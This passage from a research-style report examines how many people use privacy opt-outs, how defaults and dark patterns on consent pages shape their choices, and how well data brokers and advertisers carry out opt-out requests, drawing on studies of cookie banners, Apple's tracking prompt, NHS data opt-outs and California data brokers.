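| Choice | Share refusing | Measured among | If the person does nothing | How to refuse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR objection to the NHS platform | 0.08% | England's population | Data use continues | File an objection | September 2026 |
| AdChoices, US | 0.23% | Ad impressions on one exchange | Targeting continues | Click an icon, then choose companies on a website | Published 2020 |
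| Sale of data by large companies, California | At most 0.5% on average | Californians whose data they hold | Sale continues | Send each company a request | 2020 |
| GP data opt-out, England | 3.3% | GP patients | Data use continues | Give the GP a paper form | March 2025 |
| National data opt-out, England | 5.62% | GP patients | Data use continues | App, website, phone, email or post | May 2026 |
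| My Health Record, Australia | 9.9% | People eligible for Medicare | Government creates a record | Opt out before a deadline | January 2019 |
| Apple's prompt, Germany | 53% | AppsFlyer's sample | No tracking | One tap | 2025 |
| Apple's prompt, new devices | 72% | MyTracker's devices where the user chose | No tracking | One tap | About 2022 |

England's 5.62% is almost the same as the 5.6% of people who completed a request in the earlier invented example. Most opt-out rates measured so far are lower, so that example was fairly generous.

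### Automated decisions and social media feeds

No one appears to have published a count of how many people refuse automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing, even under Article 22 of the GDPR and Colorado's opt-out from profiling, which are both in force. California commissioned an economic assessment of its new rules before adopting them, but Behnke, Chang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the expected benefits could not be quantified (*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, 2024).

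Social media should be easier to study, because platforms can see which settings their users choose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that isn't based on profiling. But no platform seems to have published how many people use it.

The audits that the Act requires don't fill the gap. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), an analysis of the audit reports, Meta's auditors inspected Facebook and Instagram and confirmed that users could easily find and change the option. The audits left out how users experience these controls. But in a complaint against YouTube, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) calls that platform's version of the option "counter-intuitive and difficult to access".

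The steps for opting out vary by platform. According to *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, TikTok users have to open the settings, find "Content preferences" and switch off personalised feeds. LinkedIn users can switch from a menu above the feed, and Sitra rates the platform five out of five for usability. Researchers could learn a lot about the effect of a few extra taps by comparing uptake on the two platforms.

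*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) asked 6,217 people in six countries, in late 2022, which kind of feed they would prefer. Some form of personalised feed appealed to 56%, while 19.4% chose a feed without personalisation and 24.7% didn't know. The survey may have underestimated demand for feeds without personalisation because it described them as content "presented randomly", which sounds less useful than the chronological feed that LinkedIn offers. However, people who pick an option in a survey don't always change their settings.

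### How much depends on the default

The best comparison of defaults comes from opt-outs from AI training on website content. EU law lets website owners opt out with a machine-readable signal, usually a line in the robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers what they may collect. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary, and worked out who had set each signal.

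The share of listed sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. When a platform or hosting company wrote the refusal into the file by default, 60% to 95% of its sites opted out, but when owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Both groups had the same refusal available under the same EU directive.

Some of this gap may reflect differences between the platforms' customers, and Lawenda treats the results as associations. It's also hard to say what the website owners wanted, since companies' defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and many of the owners may never have thought about AI training. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" because an intermediary sets the signal on its users' behalf.

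Advertising shows a similar gap for individuals. About 0.2% refused targeting under AdChoices, while between half and five-sixths refused tracking when shown Apple's prompt. Apple changed the default, but it also asked people directly and let them refuse with one tap, so the default alone can't explain the difference. In MyTracker's figures, more than half of new devices received no request, and the default prevented apps from tracking them even though nobody had refused.

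*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* used data on billions of ad impressions in 19 countries and found that advertisers could track a smaller share of Apple traffic in the United States after Apple's change.

Asking people directly may also affect how many opt out of sharing health data. According to medConfidential, fewer than ten GP practices account for a tenth of all GP data opt-outs in England, and these practices generally ask new patients whether they want to opt out. This would fit the advertising evidence, but the group says it has no clear explanation for the high rates. Some practices may have recorded an opt-out for patients who were never asked.

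### Who opts out

Johnson, Shriver and Du found that people who opted out through AdChoices tended to be more technologically sophisticated. Opt-out rates were also higher in older and wealthier cities, but this is weaker evidence about individuals, since the people opting out in a wealthy city may not be its wealthy residents.

England's health opt-out has a different pattern. At the end of June 2021, 6.37% of people in their thirties had opted out, the highest rate of any age group, compared with 2.77% of those aged 90 and over. Before the campaign, people in their seventies had the highest rate. Tazare and colleagues also found that more women than men had opted out (5.53% against 4.41%) and that rates were not consistently higher or lower in poorer areas. Local rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, and nobody has fully explained why.

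Evidence on education is limited. The six-country survey of social media users took education into account but did not report it among the significant predictors of wanting a feed without personalisation. Older people, people with greater privacy concerns and people who knew more about how recommendations work were somewhat more likely to want one.

These differences could affect systems built on the remaining data. Tazare and colleagues calculated that if 5% of people opted out at random, a study of a rare cancer in 10 million people would have a 78% chance of detecting a real change in its rate, instead of 80%. A loss that small would put little pressure on a researcher or an AI developer. But if people with certain illnesses opt out more than others, the remaining data can show false links between conditions, and more data won't remove that error.

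### Do low rates mean that people don't mind?

Companies sometimes treat low opt-out rates as evidence that most people accept what happens to their data. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want better than their survey answers do. Pablo Chavez, a lawyer for Google, reasoned this way about the company's advertising settings. For every user who opted out, about four changed their interest categories and about ten did nothing. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* quotes his conclusion that people become more comfortable with data collection when it happens "on their terms and in full view".

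Google's ratio presumably covers people who had found the settings, and about one in 15 of them opted out. That makes it better evidence for this view than the AdChoices rate, because people who never noticed the AdChoices icon haven't shown whether they mind targeted ads.

Lack of awareness is a large part of why few people opt out, but not the only reason. In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults across the UK, 36% didn't know they could opt out of sharing their health data, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. If the share was the same in England, and everyone who had opted out knew of the right, then only about 9% of those who knew of it had used it.

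But in the same survey, 27% of people believed they had opted out, nearly five times the official rate for England. Some may have confused the opt-out with another privacy choice, and survey answers about opting out aren't very reliable. For example, women were less likely than men to report opting out, although official figures show the opposite. Even so, it would be odd to count people who believe they have opted out as happy to share their data.

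People who opt out do not always oppose the use of their data. Of the people who said they were comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out. Understanding Patient Data interprets this as caution and a wish for control.

Far more people appear to refuse when asked directly. According to medConfidential, nearly half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the NHS's current data rules. In a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, published by the campaign group People vs Big Tech in May 2024, 61% wanted social media companies to stop profiling people by default and only 9% were opposed. However, campaigners commissioned that poll, and respondents' answers had no consequences for them. Apple's prompt provides stronger evidence because it records real choices, and in most of the figures above at least half of people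 refused.

The industry reasonably replies that Apple's prompt steers people towards refusing. Apple makes other companies ask permission to "track" users but words the request for its own personalised ads differently. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom one of the two prompts at random. Acceptance was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies' apps than with Apple's own. Adding those points to Adjust's 25% acceptance rate for 2022 would still leave more than 60% refusing, but adding them to AppsFlyer's 2025 figures would produce clear majorities in favour of tracking in France and Germany. Adjust also expected acceptance to rise as more people understood the value of personalised ads.

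The wording of a prompt can therefore change the majority view, but it can't explain why refusal was 0.23% under AdChoices and about half or more under Apple. Most of that difference must come from the default and from what people had to know and do to refuse. Hoofnagle, Soltani and colleagues (2012) argued in *Behavioral Advertising* that leaving privacy to the market can deny people the chance to choose. The later evidence supports them on advertising, where a low opt-out rate is a poor measure of how many people object.

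Opt-out rates could be different for automated decisions, because a job applicant who wants to avoid a score may worry that refusing will hurt her chances. Few people would have that worry about refusing an ad. California's rules will give applicants a notice but won't make them choose. That resembles England's health opt-out more than Apple's prompt, so a single-digit opt-out rate seems likely even if many more applicants would prefer a human to decide.

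## How page design and repeated requests affect the choice

Even when the law guarantees an opt-out, the company usually designs the page where people use it. Companies often lose money when people refuse, so they have a reason to make refusing slow, confusing or easy to miss. Researchers and regulators call a design that steers or obstructs users in this way a dark pattern. Five kinds matter most for opt-outs:

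- hiding the refusal, for example by showing an "accept" button and putting "reject" behind a settings menu
- adding steps, such as a long form or a confirmation email that expires
- confusing wording, such as a double negative or a switch that doesn't show which position means "no"
- pre-set choices, such as a box that the company has already ticked
- repeated asking, or nagging, which gives people who refused another chance to agree

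### Experiments with cookie banners

Most experiments on these designs use cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. EU law makes most tracking opt-in, but many sites in effect make it opt-out. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 popular British sites and found that about a third treated visiting the site, or actions such as scrolling, as consent. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting.

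The same researchers then tested how removing the "reject all" button from a banner's first page affects consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted banners into the sites they visited in daily life, and asked them to answer according to their preferences. Removing the button raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse by opening a second page, but across all the designs they clicked "more options" only 6.9% of the time. The participants were few and mostly students, although together they answered 1,280 banners.

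A later field experiment, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), found a smaller effect. The researchers recorded how Americans responded to consent banners on thousands of websites over a week. Hiding the reject button lowered the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points on sites the researchers told people to visit, and by 9.4 points during ordinary browsing. Visual tricks had much less effect. Putting "accept" first raised consent by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2.

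The largest effects come from pre-set choices. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, randomly varied the banner shown to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One version listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. When the boxes were already ticked, 83.55% of the visitors who made an all-or-nothing choice accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, 0.16% did, or about two people out of 1,239.

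That difference arose because both versions had the same "submit" button, and most people who used the banner pressed it without touching the boxes. Whether the boxes were already ticked therefore determined what they agreed to. The consent company Cookiebot gave the researchers records of more than three million choices on its clients' sites, which showed a similar pattern. When the boxes were already ticked, 98.84% accepted, compared with 5.59% when they were empty.

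These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the banner. Among all visitors to the German site, pre-ticked boxes led about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users to accept everything. Most visitors stayed for less than ten seconds, so the experiment mainly shows how people behave when they want to read a page and leave.

### Do dark patterns work when people care about the result?

A bad choice about cookies usually has no visible consequences, and people might be more careful when they have something to lose. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested this by offering nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan that participants believed would cost them money.

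Strahilevitz (2022) reports an experiment that compared three versions of a page. The control group could accept or decline. The mild version recommended accepting, replaced "decline" with "other options" and then asked people who persisted to confirm that they didn't want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens of information that people had to wait through before they could decline. The acceptance rate was 11% in the control group, 26% with the mild version and 42% with the aggressive one.

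The aggressive version also made more people abandon the experiment. If those people are counted as refusing, its acceptance rate falls to 37%, still more than three times the control group's. A company offering a real service would have to weigh extra sign-ups against customers who leave in annoyance. An employer with far more applicants than jobs, or a lender that rejects many applicants, has less reason to worry about losing people.

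Strahilevitz later worked with Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra to test whether people can resist dark patterns when they are trying to. They built a realistic imitation of a streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up, which involved six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the dark patterns still led many of these people to give up data. The University of Chicago Department of Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* notes that having a privacy goal provided some protection.

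This result weakens the argument that motivated people can protect themselves. It isn't conclusive for job applicants, because the participants were following an instruction and had little to lose if they failed. An applicant who badly wants a human to read her application may search a page more carefully than someone testing a website.

Nagging was one of the designs in the streaming experiment. It can work even if each request has little effect, because usually only people who refuse are asked again. Suppose someone who wants to refuse has a 10% chance of agreeing to each request. After five requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

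### Opt-outs on real websites

An opt-out is easier to overlook than a cookie banner because the company doesn't have to interrupt anyone to offer it. Californian law let websites use a link to offer people the right to stop the sale of their data, and most put the link at the bottom of the page. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) describes tests of different designs on a news website with 4,357 Californian users. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan, 2023) reports that 1.4% opted out with the usual link at the bottom, compared with 12.2% for designs with visible banners.

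California has since banned several kinds of dark pattern in opt-outs. Its regulations require companies to make refusing at least as quick and easy as agreeing, avoid confusing language and minimize the number of steps. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, checked how well the rules were working by trying to opt out on 330 large companies' websites in March 2024. They counted clicks, saved screenshots and followed up on emails for two months.

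The researchers report in their summary that nearly 30% of requests failed or ended unclear, but their detailed count is 85 of 330, or 26%. On 37 sites they couldn't submit a request, for example because the page was broken or told them to telephone. On another 48, the request stalled or they couldn't tell what had happened to it. The remaining 245 include 51 sites that said they had no record of the person, which is unsurprising because the researchers used an invented name and address. A real customer might have had a different result on those sites.

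Of the 292 sites that accepted a request, 200 used at least one dark pattern, making the process harder than necessary. The most common, on 71 sites, was to make people confirm their identity, which California prohibits for this kind of request. On 56 sites, opting out took at least nine clicks. On 62 sites, people got no clear confirmation after submitting the form, though the regulations don't require one. The lack of confirmation may do lasting harm, because someone who never learns whether a request worked has less reason to make another.

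These failures mostly reduce the share of people who complete a request. The researchers submitted requests on 89% of the sites, more than the 70% in the earlier invented example. But they were determined, knew what to look for and chose only sites with an opt-out link on the homepage. Ordinary users also have to find the link, and the news website experiment suggests that most potential refusals are lost at that step.

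### Settings at AI companies

AI companies' opt-outs have some of the same problems. *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, examined 38 companies, including data brokers, dating apps and large technology firms. More than a dozen did not clearly link to their opt-out forms from their homepage or privacy policy, and Gizmodo's *The Dark Patterns Keeping You From Opting Out of Data Sharing* names Meta, Google and OpenAI among them. About a dozen businesses, including Google's Gemini, made people log in or pay for a subscription before opting out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales*.

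Meta told Gizmodo that it doesn't sell anyone's information, and OpenAI said the same about its users' data, according to SOFX's *Defense Contractors Named in EPIC Audit of 38 Firms*. A company that neither sells data nor shares it for targeted advertising may not owe people an opt-out under these laws, so a missing opt-out link isn't always a dark pattern. EPIC recorded what the pages looked like but didn't measure how many users gave up because of them.

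A company can train its own model on people's data without selling that data. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its Claude chatbot whether it could train on their conversations. The Verge reported that the request appeared in a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button for the company's new terms and, in smaller print below it, a switch that allowed training and was already on.

The German cookie experiment suggests that many people would press such a button and leave the switch alone. Some would probably take more care than they do with cookies, because they know what they have told a chatbot but few know what a cookie contains. To separate the effect of the default from the effect of this extra care, a company could preset the switch to on for half its users and off for the other half, and publish how many in each group changed it.

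### How long it would take to choose carefully

Even a banner that shows all the options equally takes time to answer. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on such a banner and visited 53 different web domains a week. If each domain showed one banner a week, answering them all would take about six and a half minutes. The researchers value this time at about $4, using the average American hourly wage of $36.

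Understanding a privacy policy takes far longer than accepting it. The best-known estimate of the reading time comes from Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's 2008 paper, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They measured the policies of popular websites, assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and got about ten minutes per policy. An American who read the policy of every site she visited in a year, roughly 1,460 sites, would need about 244 hours, or six working weeks.

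That estimate is now old, and nobody expected people to read every policy, but cookie banners have since added more to read. Nouwens and colleagues found that when British sites described the companies receiving visitors' data, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

Opt-outs from automated decisions will probably come up less often than cookie banners but take longer each time. If someone applies for 100 jobs, each employer uses an automated tool, and she spends five minutes reading each notice and five more submitting each request, she will spend about 17 hours in total. Five minutes per request is plausible, since more than a third of participants took longer in a Consumer Reports test of data broker opt-outs, which Charatan cites.

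| Task | Time for each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a cookie banner on every domain | 7.34 seconds | 53 a week | 5.6 hours a year |
| Opt out of hiring tools (invented example) | 10 minutes | 100 applications | 17 hours |
| Read the list of data recipients on every domain | 32 minutes | 53, once each | 28 hours |
| Read every privacy policy (2008 estimate) | 10 minutes | About 1,460 a year | 244 hours a year |

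Reading the policies would take about 40 times as long as clicking through the banners, so most people, unsurprisingly, decide without the information the law requires companies to give them.

### Fatigue, resignation and rational inattention

Researchers often use "consent fatigue" to cover several reasons people stop paying attention to consent requests. People may be tired of repeated requests. They may want control but believe they can't get it, which the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call digital resignation. Or they may have decided that one more privacy choice isn't worth the effort, which economists call rational inattention. All three can apply to the same person, but the remedies differ. Fewer requests would help someone who is tired, while someone who is resigned would need to see that refusing works.

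Evidence that repeated requests wear people down is limited. In a small survey attached to the German experiment, 44 of 61 people who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 said they did so out of habit. Those answers fit with people being tired of banners, but fewer than 1% of the visitors who could have taken the survey did, and annoyance at one banner doesn't prove that earlier ones wore people down.

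Farronato and colleagues randomly assigned people to see banners at most once every ten minutes or at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in what they chose. This is fairly good evidence that seeing more banners in a week doesn't change people's decisions much. However, the participants had presumably seen thousands of banners before the experiment, and a week is too short to detect habits that formed over years. If people already click automatically, extra banners can't strengthen the habit further.

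Resignation has more support in surveys. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 American adults by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance through policies that are hard to understand.

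The German survey contains some signs of the same attitude. Of 94 people who described what would happen if they declined cookies, 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. One wrote, "Nothing, of course." Another 28 expected to lose access to the site, a different reason for agreeing that matters more for jobs and loans. These surveys establish that the attitude is common, but none shows that resigned people refuse less often than others who care equally about privacy.

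The strongest evidence for rational inattention is that a little extra effort stops people refusing. In the American experiment, having to open the settings menu added about four seconds to the time a banner took, an increase of a bit more than half. At $36 an hour, four seconds is worth four cents. If people saw that they could refuse in the menu and didn't bother, they were acting as if refusing on that site was worth less than four cents to them.

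Four cents may even be a reasonable valuation, since hundreds of other sites can still collect data after someone rejects cookies on one. But many people weren't making an informed choice. More than half of participants (52.2%) believed that closing a banner without choosing meant rejecting cookies, although most American sites treat it as acceptance. Closing the banner was also the second most common response during ordinary browsing, after accepting everything, so some of the people counted as accepting tracking must have thought they had refused it.

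A minority of people will opt out even when it takes considerable effort. Utz and colleagues found that about as many visitors rejected all cookies when doing so took five or six extra clicks as when they could do it with one button. This fits the low but stable opt-out rates in several of the programmes described earlier, where a committed group opts out regardless of page design.

These explanations predict different responses to automated decisions. If inattention is mostly rational, applicants should take much more care over a score that could keep them from getting a job than over a cookie. Resigned applicants would not, because they would expect the employer to use the score anyway. After January 2027, California could learn which explanation is more accurate by comparing opt-out rates for well-paid jobs with those for casual work, although applicants for the better jobs may also be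 more afraid to opt out.

### Solove's case against managing privacy alone

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove accepts that people are often badly informed and make predictable mistakes, which better notices and education might partly correct. But he argues that even a well-informed and perfectly rational person couldn't manage her privacy through individual choices, for three reasons.

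A person might be able to judge one company's use of her data, but hundreds of companies hold data about her, and she can't keep up with them all. Companies also combine data. Each piece may seem harmless when she gives it away, yet together they may reveal something she would never have disclosed. She also has to decide at the start, when nobody can know how a company will use the data years later or what harm might follow.

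Kistler's case illustrates the second and third problems. Someone who accepts location tracking on a weather app has no reason to think about job applications. If the allegations against Eightfold are right, location data could later affect how an employer sees her. She could not have learned this from any redesign of the app's consent page, because the app's maker may not have known it either.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to an opt-out from an automated decision. The applicant makes the choice when the employer is about to use the tool, so she knows what is at stake and doesn't have to predict how her data might be used much later. She still can't see the score or what it would have been without a particular piece of data, and if she applies for 100 jobs, she still faces the problem of scale.

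People can also solve the problem of scale simply by refusing everything. Someone who always says no doesn't have to read policies or compare companies, and only needs a button that works. This may be sensible for targeted advertising, but it is much riskier for hiring or credit, where automated assessments will help some people, and someone who refuses them all can't tell which would have helped her.

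### How much better design could fix

Defenders of individual choice can reasonably reply that most people have never been offered a fair choice. The experiments give them a lot of support. People refuse more often when the reject button is put back on the first page, when consent boxes start unticked, and when opt-outs are visible. Nouwens and colleagues also found that listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, so more detail doesn't always lead people to accept everything.

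*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on designs that push people towards a choice. In the first, with 228 people, most agreed to every request whether or not the design used "dark patterns" to push them to agree. The second, with 255 people, tested "bright patterns", which pre-selected refusal or made accepting take extra steps. These led more people to refuse.

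But this success is a problem for the reply. If people refuse because a designer pre-selected refusal, their choice is no better informed than if they had accepted because of a pre-ticked box. Bright patterns protect people who don't pay attention, as an opt-in rule does, but they don't show that people are managing their own privacy.

A neutral banner is a better test of what people want, but fewer people refuse cookies on one than privacy advocates might hope. When Farronato and colleagues showed people a banner with equally prominent options during ordinary browsing, 61% still accepted all cookies. The researchers conclude that, if each site must ask separately, people would be best off with clear banners that count closing the banner as acceptance. They estimate that this would be worth about $0.60 more per user a week than current American practice.

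That conclusion depends on who took part. People who agree to install a research extension that monitors their browsing are probably less worried about tracking than average. A later version of the study, *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), reports that separate American and European samples expressed similar attitudes to privacy, which makes this less of a concern. The estimate also counts only effects on the person choosing and leaves out what their data reveal about others.

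In most of the figures for Apple's prompt, about half or more of users refused tracking, so a rough calculation can assume that 50% of people would refuse the sale of their data if someone asked them plainly and they could do it with one tap. With the usual link at the bottom of the page, 1.4% refused. A visible banner raised this to 12.2%, which closes about a fifth of the gap between 1.4% and the assumed 50%. To close the rest, a company would have to stop people and make them answer, as Apple's prompt does.

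The two figures come from different groups answering different questions, and Apple's wording probably encourages refusal, so the true share could be well above or below a fifth. Still, the calculation suggests that banning tricks and requiring visible links would leave most of the gap. Nearly nine in ten people who saw the banners on the news site didn't opt out.

An employer using a hiring tool could ask every applicant whether she wants a person to assess her instead, with two equally prominent buttons and neither selected by default. This would remove nearly all the obstacles in this section and add only a few seconds to each application, but California's rules don't require it. The applicant still wouldn't know whether people who choose the recruiter get as many interviews as people who accept the score, and the page could show her this only if the employer had measured it.

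## Whether companies carry out the requests they receive

After someone opts out, the company has to find her records, stop selling or using them, and tell vendors and buyers that she opted out. She can see almost none of this. Much of the evidence comes from data brokers, which sell data about people they have no direct relationship with, because California requires them to register and publish how many requests they receive.

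In May and June 2020, a few months after California's privacy law took effect, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had 543 volunteers ask 214 registered data brokers to stop selling their data. In 18% of requests, the broker clearly confirmed that it had stopped or soon would. In at least 14%, the volunteer gave up or couldn't finish. In about 46%, the volunteer was still waiting or unsure what had happened. Many of those requests were no more than two days old when the volunteer last reported on them, but 81 volunteers were still waiting after 21 days, about as long as the law gave brokers to act. Some brokers that didn't reply may have complied, since California didn't then require companies to confirm an opt-out.

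### Finding the right records

Before a broker can stop selling someone's records, it has to find them using the identifier it files them under. A broker that sells lists of email addresses needs the person's email address, while one that sells phone location data may need their advertising ID, a 32-character string generated by the phone's operating system. Many volunteers struggled to find their advertising IDs, and in 8 of 20 cases they declined to provide an advertising or customer ID. Infinite Media, which buys mailing lists for its clients, asked which company had contacted the volunteer so that it could trace the source of the data. One volunteer couldn't say, because she had received nothing she could connect to Infinite Media.

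Names and addresses are easier to supply, but they can point to the wrong person. He, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, tested paid services that find customers' records on brokers' sites and try to get them removed. On average, only 41.1% of the records the services found belonged to the right customer, and 48.2% of the records they found were removed. A broker should find the right record more often, because it can search its whole database. But if it picks the wrong one, it will suppress a stranger's data and keep selling the requester's.

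The broker may also hold nothing about her yet. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues sent requests to California's registered brokers in late 2025 on behalf of two invented people. Of the 358 brokers that received an opt-out, 66 correctly replied that they had no data, and 11 of those added the person to an opt-out list. Without a record of her refusal, a broker could start selling her data as soon as it acquires some.

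### Checking who is asking

Companies have good reason to check identity when someone asks to see or delete data, because an impostor could steal or erase another person's records, and California requires them to do so. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must match at least two reliable pieces of information before it reveals which categories of data it holds. To release the data themselves, it needs at least three matches and a signed declaration. These checks work badly with data brokers, because a person has to give new data to a company that may know nothing about her just to prove her identity.

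An opt-out carries less risk because an impostor could only stop the sale of someone's data. California's ban on identity checks for opt-outs therefore makes sense, though a company may still reject a request if it has documented, good-faith reasons to consider it fraudulent. Despite the ban, 22% of brokers in the test with invented people required identity verification for an opt-out, and another 39% asked for more information than they seemed to need.

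Matching and verification can be hard to tell apart. A broker might reasonably want a date of birth to distinguish two people with the same name. A photo of a driving licence is harder to justify, and Consumer Reports volunteers refused to provide a picture of their ID in 10 of the 17 cases where one was demanded.

Their caution was sensible. X-Mode, a location data broker, sent a marketing email to an address it had received through an opt-out request, a use the law prohibits. In 2025, three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people. Another broker, when confirming a deletion, included a sample of its records that contained information about real people.

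### What 522 data brokers did

The most complete study of brokers' compliance is by Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*. They read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in California, in June 2025 and again 45 days after a reporting deadline of July 1. By then, each broker should have published how many requests it had received in 2024 to

- delete data,
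- reveal what data it collects,
- reveal what data it sells and to whom,
- stop selling or sharing data, and
- limit the use of sensitive data.

Only 9.2% of brokers met all the reporting duties after the deadline, and 45% published no counts. These figures measure only reporting, and a broker could honour every request without publishing anything. The 9.2% also reflects a strict standard, since a broker that left out one count failed. But even for opt-outs, one of the two most widely reported types of request, only 53% published a count.

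The researchers then examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests. Their sample included brokers that published nothing and brokers with low and high counts, and they weighted the results to represent all 522. They found that 43% of brokers made it impossible to exercise every right in the law, and 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder.

| Problem in the request process | Share of brokers |
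|---|---|
| No way to exercise at least one right | 43% |
| Separate forms for the same information | 43% |
| Identity check where the law forbids one | 37% |
| Too much text to search or scroll through | 30% |
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) | 21% |
| Sensitive or hard-to-find information required | 20% |
| Broken link, email address or phone number | 10% |
| No privacy policy | 3% |

About 84% of brokers offered a way to opt out of the sale of data. The 43% figure is lower because it covers all six rights in the law. Opting out was much harder with some brokers than others, and one made people solve eight CAPTCHAs in a row.

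The number of requests varied even more. The median broker that published counts received 3,268 requests in 2024, but one received 29.6 million. The mean was about 461,800, 141 times the median. The researchers found no statistically significant link between how many requests a broker received and its income, its number of employees or the kinds of data it said it collected.

Services that submit opt-out requests for many people may explain some of the largest totals. The 48 registered brokers that take part in WebChoices, an advertising industry tool, received 58% more opt-outs on average than the other registered brokers. A broker may therefore have a high count because a popular service lists it, rather than because people object to it more than to its competitors.

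Brokers that received fewer requests were also more likely to leave out some rights (55% versus 18%). A poor process may have discouraged people from making requests, or companies that received few requests may have seen little reason to improve their process.

Brokers that published figures reported fulfilling more than 80% of most types of request, compared with 70% in the invented example at the start. But those figures leave out everyone who couldn't submit a request, and nobody has checked them. There is good reason to doubt them, because when the researchers later compared 457 brokers' published figures with those the same brokers had filed with the state for the same year, the figures were identical for only 27 brokers.

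### Leaving compliance to the brokers

Gueorguieva and colleagues put much of the blame on lawmakers for delegating compliance to the companies they were regulating. A broker decides whether it must register, designs its own request process and publishes its counts on its own website in any format. California's attorney general expected researchers and campaigners to use the counts to identify companies that systematically denied requests. Doing so meant reading hundreds of privacy policies by hand, because the policies varied too much for the researchers' automated method to work well. The researchers recommend standard request forms and a single machine-readable collection of all brokers' figures.

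Weak penalties are another explanation, which the researchers also accept. A broker risks a fine of $200 a day for failing to register or to delete data on time, but nothing for failing to publish its counts. The study can't separate the effect of delegation from the effect of having no fine for not publishing, because every broker faced both. Reporting did rise significantly after the July deadline, so some brokers apparently responded to a clear date even without the threat of a fine.

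Companies can also lawfully refuse some requests. The law's definition of personal information excludes public government records, and the law exempts health data as well as federally regulated credit and financial data. For each of these three kinds of exempt data, only 4% to 6% of brokers told the state that the relevant federal law applied to them, so exemptions can't justify most of the problems in the table. But the exempt data may be what a lender or landlord relies on. If a broker keeps selling someone's data without explaining why, that person can't tell whether the broker is using an exemption or ignoring the request.

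### Passing a refusal through the advertising chain

When someone opts out on a website, the site must either stop sending her data to advertising companies or tell them that she has refused. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's standards body, designed a four-character code for telling them. For example, "1YYN" means that the site told the visitor about her right to opt out and that she used it.

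Aziz and Wilson, in *Johnny Still Can't Opt-out* (2024), used computers in California to check how far the code travelled on 10,000 of the most popular websites. Only 8.2% of the sites had adopted the system. On those sites, the researchers traced the chains of requests in which one company's software calls another's to deliver an ad or a tracker. The median chain was five steps long, but only 17.9% of the chains contained the code at all, and most of those contained it in just one request. Even if a site had recorded a refusal correctly, most companies further along the chain would never have received it.

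The researchers also visited the sites with a browser set to refuse the sale of data. The code changed to show an opt-out on 46.1% of the sites that used it. But the number of tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit, barely changed.

The IAB has since introduced a newer code that covers the laws of several states and countries. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, tested both codes on nearly 7,900 websites between August and November 2025. For each code, about 47% of the sites that had adopted it recorded a refusal. In the baseline test, 82.7% of advertisers never received either code.

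Advertising companies changed their behaviour more than in the earlier study. After the researchers opted out, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, depending on the opt-out method, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. Opting out through a site's own privacy tool worked better than through the browser.

A website can sometimes legally keep loading a tracking pixel after a person opts out, because California lets websites keep sending data to "service providers", whose contracts forbid them to use the data for their own purposes. Those contracts are private, so outside researchers can't tell which companies have them. Some advertisers might also receive refusals in a format that the researchers didn't recognise. However, about 69% of the advertisers that ran scripts on these sites never checked the browser's signal or either code, so most of them probably couldn't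 have treated people who refused any differently.

### What changed when California revised its law

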